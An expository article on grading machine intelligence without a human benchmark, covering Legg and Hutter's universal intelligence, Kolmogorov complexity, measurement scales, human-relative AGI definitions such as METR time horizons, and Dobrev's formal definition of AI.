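# Defining levels of machine intelligence without a human reference point

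## Programs, environments and scales of measurement

A level of machine intelligence is a grade on a scale that places one system above, below or equal to another. Many definitions of artificial intelligence have only one grade, set by human performance. *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2012) counts a program as AI if it copes "not worse than a human" in an arbitrary world. A program that beats every human meets this condition, and so does a second program that beats the first. The definition gives both the same grade, so it doesn't explain what it would mean for the second to be more intelligent.

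In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) explain why IQ-style rankings work badly for machines. An IQ score gives a person's standing within a larger group, because psychologists fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. The group of machines also keeps changing as technology advances, so an unchanged program could lose points every year. Legg and Hutter instead want an absolute measure, which requires a way of describing systems and tasks without reference to humans.

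### The agent and its environment

The usual description of a program and its environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The program is called an *agent*, and the *environment* is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The *history* is the full record of these exchanges so far.

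Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. In each round the environment tosses two coins, and before they settle the agent guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. The observation is how the coins landed. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 averages 0.5 per round, while an agent that always guesses 2 averages 0.25. If each coin is instead biased to land heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and the agent that always guesses 1 averages only 0.18. An agent that keeps count of past rounds would switch to guessing 2.

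A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess whichever number has come up most often". A policy may also use chance, giving a probability for each action. The definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent. Legg and Hutter also count a human pressing buttons on a keyboard as an agent, so a person can be measured on the scale without being its unit.

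The test includes a reward because a tester cannot assume that an arbitrary machine understands instructions. Animal researchers have the same difficulty and solve it by using food as the reward. But they know that an animal that scores badly may have failed at the task or may never have found out what the task was.

Even within one environment, ranking two agents requires deciding how long to measure them. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per step, and another that averages 0.2 while exploring for 80 steps and then earns 1.0 per step. The first leads after 100 steps, with about 90 points to 36, but the second leads after 1,000, with 936 to about 900.

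### Pass marks and scales

In Dobrev's proposed test, an examiner puts a program into several artificial worlds, gives it time to learn, and then checks whether it meets a requirement, for example at least nine victories to every loss over the next hundred steps. Programs with 91 and 99 victories both pass, so the test sorts programs into two groups but doesn't rank them within either group. A series of rising pass marks would provide a scale, though perhaps a weak one.

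How much information a scale gives depends on its type. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers matters. Stevens's classic example is mineral hardness, which geologists rate from 1 to 10. Any other rising series of numbers would work as well, and the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9.

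On an *interval* scale, equal gaps mean equal differences, but the zero is a convention. Celsius temperatures and calendar dates are examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, so the factor of two disappears. A *ratio* scale has a real zero, so "twice as much" makes sense and stays true in any unit. Length and the number of eggs in a box are both measured on ratio scales.

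Different claims about two superhuman systems require different types of scale. "The second is more intelligent" requires only an ordinal scale. "The second is as far above the first as the first is above us" requires an interval scale, and "twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale. Stevens classed the intelligence scales of his day as ordinal, though he thought they were meant to approximate interval scales. A later version of his classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, also lists raw test scores as ordinal. So if one program answers 80 questions correctly and another answers 40, the first has twice as many correct answers but not necessarily twice the ability.

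Stevens warned that a mean computed on an ordinal scale is wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, although he accepted that researchers often got useful results this way. His classification of scales met with general approval, but its implications for measurement theory are still disputed. His warning is enough to show that anyone who grades a machine by averaging its results over many tasks has to explain why a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another.

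### Why simple environments come first

If one agent earns more reward at chess and another earns more at Go, ranking them overall requires deciding how much each game counts. A short list of games can be weighted equally. But a computer can simulate infinitely many environments, and any equal positive weight would add up to infinity across them, so a measure that includes them all must give some more weight than others.

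Legg and Hutter's own score, universal intelligence, gives more weight to simpler environments. They justify this by *Occam's razor*, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Take the test question "2, 4, 6, 8, what comes next?" Nearly everyone answers 10, from the rule $2k$. But the rule $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, and it gives 58 for the fifth. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same choice at every step, since many environments would have produced the history it has seen. Giving simpler environments more weight favours, on average, agents that follow Occam's razor.

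The words "on average" matter because a less intelligent player can do better in a particular environment. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes one after another and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes, and any sensible player has learned to do so by the thirteenth round. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Success in a single environment is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, and a measure has to cover many environments.

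A complex environment can also be easy, because it may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments only by how hard they are to describe, regardless of how hard it is to do well in them.

They support the razor partly by pointing out that IQ tests already mark 10 as the correct answer. That is evidence about what people call intelligent, so the choice of principle still involves some human judgement. But no human's performance sets the threshold or the unit.

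### Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity

Weighting environments by simplicity requires a measure of simplicity, and the standard one counts the bits in a computer program. A *Turing machine* is a minimal mathematical model of a computer. The version used in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2008) has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that stands over one cell. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it applies the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head, which determines what the head writes, whether it then moves left or right, and which state comes next. If the machine reaches a special halting state, it stops, and what it leaves on the tape is its output; otherwise it runs forever. According to a thesis of the logician Alonzo Church, which Dobrev also adopts,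 for any calculating device there is a program that models it. A *universal* Turing machine accepts a description of any other machine as part of its input and reproduces that machine's behaviour, much as one laptop can run different software. A program is then a string of bits given to a universal machine as input.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols,

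$$K(x) = \min\{\,l(p) : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $l(p)$ is the length of the program $p$, and $U$ is the universal machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*.

A one-line program can print a million-bit string that consists of 01 repeated half a million times. For a string that records a million tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) gives the counting argument for this. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than the string itself. For $c = 20$, that is fewer than one in a million.

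Environments have complexity in the same sense. Legg and Hutter number the computable environments and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. By this measure, the coin game is simple, and a detailed simulation of a city would be complex.

All this depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The dependence has a limit, which Shen explains by way of self-extracting archives. If you send a friend a compressed file and doubt that she has the software to open it, you can attach the software. The message grows by the size of the software, however large the file is. Likewise, suppose that $V$ is a rival machine and that $v$ is a program that makes $U$ imitate $V$. Then

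$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + l(v)$$

for every string $x$. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities of a string never differ by more than a constant, and the constant depends on the two machines alone.

Legg and Hutter call the constant small for reasonable machines. Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave the definition in 1965, expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, estimate 10,000 to 100,000 bits. They reason that the constant is in effect the size of an interpreter for one language written in another, and that even on 8-bit computers an interpreter for a language like Pascal filled several kilobytes. They call the analogy rough, and they also cite a very compact design by John Tromp, whose universal program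 takes only 425 bits.

A string's measured complexity can differ by any amount between reference machines designed to make it differ. Delahaye and Zenil describe how to build a long random-looking string into the reference machine so that a very short program can output it. This method can reverse which of two given strings counts as simpler.

The choice of machine hardly matters for long objects, since a text of many millions of bits has much the same complexity on any sensible machine. It matters more for short programs, which receive most of the weight in a weighting by simplicity. In Legg and Hutter's score, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a shift of ten bits changes the weight about a thousandfold, and a shift of 10,000 bits effectively removes the environment. Leonid Levin, another founder of the theory, wrote that where complexity appears in an exponent,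 only a constant of some tens of bits is acceptable in practice. Nobody has found an agreed way to pick the machine, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this as one of the field's outstanding problems.

### Computable, approximable and undecidable

A quantity is *computable* if some program, given any input, eventually stops and prints the right value. The length of a string is computable, but its Kolmogorov complexity is not. Suppose a program could compute it. A larger program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The number "a billion" takes about 30 bits to write, and the rest of the code has a fixed length, say a million bits. The larger program would therefore describe, in about a million bits, a string that has no description shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.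 However long the code is, a large enough target number produces the same contradiction.

Complexity can still be approximated, though only from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that runs every program up to slightly more than the length of the string for a fixed number of steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string, and then repeats this with more steps. The estimate never rises, and after some finite time it is exactly right. But no general method can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print the string. Ordinary file compression also gives only an upper bound, so a file that compresses to a small size must be simple, but one that compresses poorly may be simple too.

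A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single program answers it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If a program could answer it, one could find the complexity of any string by discarding the candidate programs that never stop, running the others to the end and taking the length of the shortest one that outputs the string. Complexity is not computable, so no such program exists. Many individual cases are still easy. Running a program that stops will eventually show that it does, and Vitányi notes that researchers have settled the question for all Turing machines with fewer than five states.

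Proof has a similar limit. Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal theory whose theorems are all true can prove that a string's complexity is above $n$ only when $n is below some fixed bound. Shen roughly estimates that this bound is at most 100,000 for the usual theories. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above 100,000, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it.

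## How human-relative definitions work and where they stop

Most definitions of machine intelligence in use are *human-relative*, meaning that their threshold or unit is the performance of some person or group of people. They rely on observations of how well people do on a task, which anyone can make, whereas Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed.

### What the main definitions measure

The oldest human-relative definition comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the *Turing test*, an observer exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and has to work out which is which. The machine passes if it successfully pretends to be human. The AI pioneer McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, called the test one-sided because a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent without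 knowing enough about people to imitate one. Passing may prove less than McCarthy thought, since he himself mentioned that rather dumb programs fool some people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, add that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass some versions of the test.

Dobrev objected that the Turing test mixes intelligence with knowledge. He compared it to defining a computer as a box with windows, buttons and some nice games, which describes the software along with the machine. His own definition, a program that copes no worse than a human in an arbitrary world, requires only the ability to learn, so a newborn baby would count as intelligent. He used human performance to set a fair expectation for each environment because no program could do well in all of them. In some, nothing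 the program does makes any difference, and others are too complicated for anyone. He conceded that this comparison with a human was the only part of the definition he had not formalized.

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with levels of *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator. A Level 1 or "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The next three levels start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 or "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks.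 In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1, because it had reached Level 2 in short essays and simple coding but not in most other tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten domains, including mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10%. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

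*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) also lists ten mental faculties but doesn't add up the scores for them. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. A system could be ahead of nearly everyone in one faculty and below the median in another.

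METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses time as its unit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. For each AI system they then fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the expert's time. With time on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

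where $t$ is the expert's time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. With $h = 4$ hours and $\beta = 1$, a system would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These are hours of human work, and the machine may need far fewer.

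### Two programs that both pass

Suppose chess program A beats every human player, and program B beats A in every game. Dobrev's definition gives both programs the same grade. Morris and colleagues' scale also puts both at Level 5, its highest level, because each outperforms 100% of humans. Only games between A and B show that B is stronger. Testing them against more people doesn't help, because everyone loses to both.

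A finer scale has the same problem if it ends at human performance. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, rates systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes. Each axis has a lower anchor $L$ and an upper anchor $U$, which may be the performance of a team of experts. A raw result $r$ becomes

$$\phi(r) = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{r-L}{U-L}\right)\right).$$

With $L = 20$ and $U = 60$, results of 30 and 50 become 0.25 and 0.75, but results of 70 and 700 both become 1.

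GPT-5 reached a limit of this kind in 2025, when it got the full 10% for mathematics. AI mathematics kept improving after that. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI, many with proofs that a computer can check. A system that can do this also gets 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues probably wouldn't call that a fault, since they were defining human-level AI and deliberately left out the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people.

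Superhuman ability is a handicap in the Turing test, because a machine that instantly multiplied two twenty-digit numbers would reveal that it wasn't human. Dobrev (2013) observed in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI* that a very capable program would have to hide its intelligence to pass.

| Definition | People used for comparison | Result for a system better than all of them |
|---|---|---|
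| Turing test | The person in the test | A pass, if the system hides its advantage |
| Dobrev's one-sentence definition | "A human" | AI |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Adults who have the skill | Level 5 |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | 100% |
| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | A sample of adults with upper secondary education | Ahead of the whole sample in all ten faculties |
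| Time horizon (METR) | Experts in the task | No fixed maximum, but every task needs a human time |

Time horizons are the exception, because a number of hours has no built-in maximum. Two systems that both beat most experts on short tasks can still have different horizons. In practice, the measurements become poor near the top of the range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Its confidence interval for the model Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody could say by how much. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its *February 2026 progress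 report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated.

The unit is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

Longer tasks would extend the scale, but perhaps not for long. A METR researcher's 2026 essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raises the possibility that the whole concept breaks down for tasks that take several weeks. An hour of debugging is hard to share out, but a team can divide up a large project, so the time the project takes depends on the size of the team. Counting total hours of labour would avoid some of this problem, but a team also spends hours on coordination that one person wouldn't need. For a task that no human has completed,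 the human time can only be guessed.

### Which human?

Dobrev's definition compares a program with "a human", and Dobrev asked which one. Even requiring the program to beat everybody doesn't pick out a fixed set of programs, as he shows with chess. If a chess program has to play better than the current world champion, an unchanged program may qualify one year and fail another, because the champion has improved or someone else has won the title.

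A real person is also a poor standard because people get tired and bored, and eventually die. Dobrev's original definition puts no limit on how long a program runs, and it is the average success over that whole time that counts. Suppose that a person averages 0.9 for $T$ steps and then dies. In Dobrev's scoring, a player who makes the same move forever, as a dead one in effect does, averages 0.5. After $n$ steps, the person's average is

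$$\frac{0.9\,T + 0.5\,(n-T)}{n} = 0.5 + \frac{0.4\,T}{n},$$

which approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows. In the long run, a program that always makes the same move copes no worse than this person, so almost any program would count as AI. Dobrev avoids the problem by specifying an *abstract human* who is always in good shape. But no examiner can test an abstract human, and the main attraction of using people was that one can observe them.

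More recent definitions compare systems with a particular group of people, and the choice of group affects the grade. Suppose one adult in a hundred has trained in some skill, and every trained person is better at it than every untrained one. A system that matches the median trained person is at Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale, two levels below "Exceptional", but it is also ahead of 99.5% of all adults.

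Even a fixed group is hard to use at the top of the range, because "better than everyone" depends on the single best person. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. On average, about one adult in a thousand, or several million people worldwide, would still beat the best person in a random sample of a thousand.

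A phrase such as "better than the average human" leaves more unstated than which humans are meant. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, lists two other missing details, which are the tasks and the conditions of access and effort. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several types of definition. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, but definitions based on capability levels, psychological testing or efficiency of learning did not. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other judges might classify some cases differently, but the overall finding that the definitions disagree is easy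 to believe.

### A standard that moves

The performance of any group of people also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. They point out that both definitions are relative to human performance, which improves as people acquire better technology and education. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task.

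Human baselines used in testing can already depend on AI. Burnell and colleagues argue that people in a baseline study should have at least the same tools as the AI system, because otherwise a system with a search engine would be compared with people working from memory. But if one of those tools is a capable AI model, the "human" baseline will partly measure that model.

Genewein and colleagues keep the standard from moving by limiting the human experts to the technology available in 2010. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of these experts, well coordinated and working on a single problem for ten years. It should also work at least ten times faster. They chose the numbers so that the group would resemble an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, but be too small to build an ASI of its own.

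Fixing the date keeps the standard from changing, but it makes the comparison hypothetical. Twenty thousand experts would put 200,000 person-years of work into each problem. Nobody can run that experiment even once, let alone for virtually all tasks, so judging whether a system is an ASI would require estimating what such a group could have done. The history of real research fields would provide some evidence. The standard also includes machines, because the experts could use the technology of 2010. Chess programs were already stronger than any human player by then, so the experts' best way to play chess would be to run one.

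Comparing systems with the larger group doesn't rank the ones that beat it, either. One could try to add levels by enlarging the group further, to a million experts and then to everybody alive. Genewein and colleagues count the best result that any individual or part of the group could achieve, so adding people can never lower the standard, and the levels would be in order. But the series ends once the group includes everyone. Giving the group more time instead, say a thousand years, would let it develop new technology and perhaps build an ASI, and then the standard would no longer be human performance. A larger group therefore only postpones the problem, though it may do so for a long time, since no existing system is known to outperform an entire research field across the board.

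Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence". On this definition, a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. If $V$ is a score for general intelligence, $S$ the system and $H$ the humans, the condition is

$$V(S + H) \approx V(S).$$

They decided against it because it may set the bar much higher, and because it could suggest that people have no role left, when in fact people are needed to use an ASI for things that people find worthwhile. The definition also presupposes a score $V$ that still works for systems far beyond human ability, and $V$ would be needed to separate two systems that both satisfy the condition. Genewein and colleagues' candidate is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which they refer to informally when they argue that intelligence is a continuum and that ASI lies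 well above AGI on it.

### Carrying a human unit beyond human performance

A unit based on people can also measure other things. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give the example of the foot, a unit that one can base on the average human foot and then use to measure other objects. They try to do the same for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, using the world's population as the reference.

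They start from public test questions with known human success rates, taken from sources such as the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. A language model rates how much each question demands of each ability, following a published set of rubrics. Language models also estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly, given the results and background of the people who actually took the test. If that share is $p$, the difficulty level is

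$$L = -\log_B p.$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the full sample's success rate. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, and the correlation with the true rates was above 0.92. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the error was 12 to 16 points and the correlation roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83 with those of the full TIMSS sample, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse there. This is discouraging for a method meant to extrapolate to all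 of humanity, although Romero and colleagues expect better models and data to help.

They also found that one step on the rubrics changes difficulty by different amounts for different abilities. Each step up reduced the estimated share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for the amount of material in a question and about 5 for knowledge, but made hardly any difference for comprehension. For social reasoning, difficulty appeared to fall as the rated demand rose, probably because the data contained too few hard questions.

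The larger difficulty arises above the human range. The world has about eight billion people, so the lowest nonzero success rate that a human population can show is one in eight billion, which is level 9.9 in base 10. If nobody can answer a question, then $p = 0$ and the formula gives no finite level. Success rates can't be added together to extend the scale in the way that one-foot lengths can be laid end to end to measure a mountain. The rubrics could continue above the human range, but human data would no longer calibrate them there.

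Equal steps in human rarity may also not correspond to equal steps in ability for a machine. McCarthy noted that repeating back a long string of digits correlates well with other abilities in children but is trivial for even very limited computers. Romero and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that human and AI errors do correlate, given a good indicator of difficulty. The evidence covers the range where people and machines both sometimes fail, so it supports using a common scale in that range.

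### Measuring the speed of learning

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject human performance as the natural reference point. They argue that humans specialize in the tasks that mattered during their evolution, and that people overlook this because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. A list of tasks humans can do is therefore a narrow basis for defining general intelligence.

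Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply seems more relevant to choosing a yardstick, because a test measures what people can do within a lifetime.

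Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, as well as learn useful tasks they can't. This definition still includes a human threshold, which doesn't distinguish between two systems that can both learn to exceed humans at every task. But they also measure how quickly a system acquires new skills, which requires no comparison with humans. If one system takes ten hours to reach a given standard in an unfamiliar game and another takes one hour, the second learned ten times as fast, whether or not any person could learn the game.

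If the measure covers more than one task, it needs weights, as does an overall ranking across chess and Go. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks to those with "utility" but don't define the term, though they mention economic value and agreement within society as possibilities. Both depend on what people want, so humans would still decide which tasks count, even though human performance is no longer the score to beat.

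### Why researchers keep the human reference

McCarthy answered "Not yet" in 2007 to the question of whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that didn't depend on human intelligence. Researchers understood only some of the mechanisms of intelligence, he explained, so they couldn't say in general which kinds of computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. He didn't regard human IQ tests as a solution. IQ began as a ratio between the age at which children normally reach a certain score and the age of the child who reached it, which doesn't carry over to programs because they have no comparable childhood.

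Legg and Hutter published their score in the same year. Dobrev (2018) later replied to McCarthy directly in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*. His formal version gives a program an IQ between 0 and 1 without reference to people. But he had to choose a minimum for calling a program AI, and he admitted that his figure of 0.7 was arbitrary and that he would change it if it turned out to be far from the human level. McCarthy's point therefore holds in a weaker form, since one can calculate a score without humans but still refers to them when deciding which scores count as "intelligent".

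Many practical decisions depend on how a system compares with people. An employer wants to know whether a system can do a job that a person does now, and a regulator may want to know whether it gives an amateur the abilities of an expert. Neither could tell from a universal intelligence score of 0.83 alone. Morris and colleagues intend each of their levels to come with its own tests and list of risks, much as the standard levels of driving automation gave policymakers a common vocabulary for self-driving cars. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The practical stakes are also a reason to state the reference group openly. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI also decides when it has "arrived", which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

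Human results also help people interpret an unfamiliar scale. Temperature scales use the freezing and boiling points of water as references but extend far beyond both. Human performance could similarly serve as a familiar point on a scale of machine intelligence without setting its unit or upper limit. Finding that point would take some care. Dobrev notes that a person doesn't follow one fixed strategy, that the result depends on how much time the person gets and how seriously they take the task, and that even a newborn has had some training in the womb. The same person could therefore score quite differently under different test conditions.

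## Dobrev's definition with one AI for each level

Dobrev traces his first formal definition of AI to a 2004 remark by Professor Dimiter Skordev, who told him that the one-sentence version (a program that copes no worse than a human in an arbitrary world) was not formal at all. In *Formal Definition of AI*, Dobrev (2005) replaced the human with a set of numbers, one of which he called the level of intelligence. Each value of that number gives a different definition of AI. He assumed that at some level the AI would be more intelligent than a person, but he couldn't say which.

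### Life as a series of games

An environment in this definition has a set of internal states and a starting state. One function takes the current state and the program's action and gives the next state. Another gives the observation that the program receives there. Dobrev calls the whole run of a program in one environment a "life", and he divides every life into games. A game lasts fewer than 1,000 steps and ends with a victory, a loss or a draw. The program's success is

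$$\text{Success} = \frac{2 \times \text{victories} + \text{draws}}{2 \times \text{games}},$$

so a victory counts 1, a draw counts ½ and a loss counts 0. A program with 60 victories, 20 draws and 20 losses has a success of 140/200, or 0.7.

Dobrev introduced games to exclude *fatal errors*, mistakes a program can never recover from. A program that learns by trial and error could ruin its whole life with one move before it had learned anything. If the games are short and independent, a mistake can ruin at most one game.

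At first Dobrev let lives go on forever and took the value that success approaches in the long run, but some lives have no such value. If a program wins one game, loses the next two, wins the next four, loses the next eight and so on, its success keeps swinging between about ⅔ and ⅓. In such cases Dobrev took the midpoint of the two extremes, which is ½ here.

### Perfect programs that need endless time

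With endless lives, some very simple programs are perfect. Dobrev calls them "trivial decisions", meaning trivial solutions, and numbers them TD1 to TD6.

TD2 works in deterministic environments, where the same actions always bring the same result. It tries the possible sequences of actions, one per game, until one wins, and then repeats that one forever. If no sequence wins, it repeats one that draws. With two possible actions and games of up to 1,000 steps, there are about $10^{301}$ sequences to try. This doesn't matter in an endless life, because if TD2 loses $N$ games and then wins all the others, its success after $n$ games is $(n-N)/n$, which approaches 1 however large $N$ is.

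Nothing copes better than TD2, so it copes no worse than a human and satisfies the one-sentence definition. Dobrev found it suspicious that such a simple program could do this. In response, he let environments behave randomly, so that a sequence that won once might lose the next time.

The best way to play a random game is a calculation Dobrev calls Max-Sum, which works backwards from the end of the game. Where the program has a choice, it takes the option with the highest expected success, and where chance decides, it averages the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If one action wins with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses, while another always draws, Max-Sum scores them 0.6 and 0.5 and picks the first. A chess program, which expects its opponent to choose the worst outcome for it, would choose the draw. In Dobrev's own example, a commuter walks to the parking lot and takes the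 bus only if the car has been stolen, while someone who always assumed the worst would go straight to the bus stop.

Max-Sum requires the probabilities, which aren't available to a program in a new environment. TD4 estimates them from experience. It usually plays the best move according to its current statistics, but occasionally tries another. If it experiments rarely enough, its long-run success stays within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Dobrev calls $\varepsilon$ the program's "courage". A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings TD4 closer to the best possible success, but it takes longer to learn.

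Both programs are useless in practice. A player who moves at random against a fixed chess opponent will eventually win by accident, but this would take far too long. Dobrev therefore limited a life to 100 games, or at most 100,000 steps (the paper gives 10,000 by mistake). In 100 games, TD2 can try only 100 of its $10^{301}$ sequences.

The length of a life now affects which program ranks higher, as it did for Legg and Hutter's quick learner and slow explorer. Dobrev accepts this and treats learning time and level of intelligence as separate qualities. He notes that people take about a year to learn to walk, much longer than most animals.

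### The level as a cap on complexity

Even with a finite life, the exam wouldn't be useful if the environments were completely arbitrary, because anything could follow anything. Dobrev thinks people cope well because they assume the world is simple, and that they are lost when it isn't. He therefore admits only environments that a small Turing machine can generate. He measures a machine's size by its number of states, plus an allowance for each random choice built into it. The largest size allowed is the *level of intelligence*, which he set at 20.

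Every machine within the cap has the same weight, but simple environments still count for more. Adding a state that a machine never enters gives a larger machine with the same behaviour, so many more machines in the set produce a simple environment than a complicated one. Equal weighting therefore has the effect of Occam's razor, although which environments are simple depends on the design of the machine.

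The set is finite but very large. With five symbols, the rule table of a 20-state machine has 100 entries. Each entry specifies one of 20 next states, one of five symbols and one of two directions, so it has 200 possible values. This gives $200^{100}$, or about $10^{230}$, deterministic machines with 20 states.

Some of these machines would compute forever without producing an observation, and no general check can find them all in advance. Dobrev therefore sets time limits. The program receives a draw if a machine runs for 800 of its own small steps without responding, or if a game runs for 1,000 steps without a result.

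### TD5 and the 70% pass mark

Because lives are finite and the number of environments is limited, a best program must exist. TD5 goes through every policy for 100 games, calculates its average success over all the environments, and plays the policy with the highest average. The program is easy to write, but the calculation would take so long that it would never make its first move. Even with two actions and five observations, the minimum Dobrev allows, the number of policies for the first ten steps has about 735,000 digits. Dobrev compares TD5 to a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. TD5 also has no instructions for what to do after game 100.

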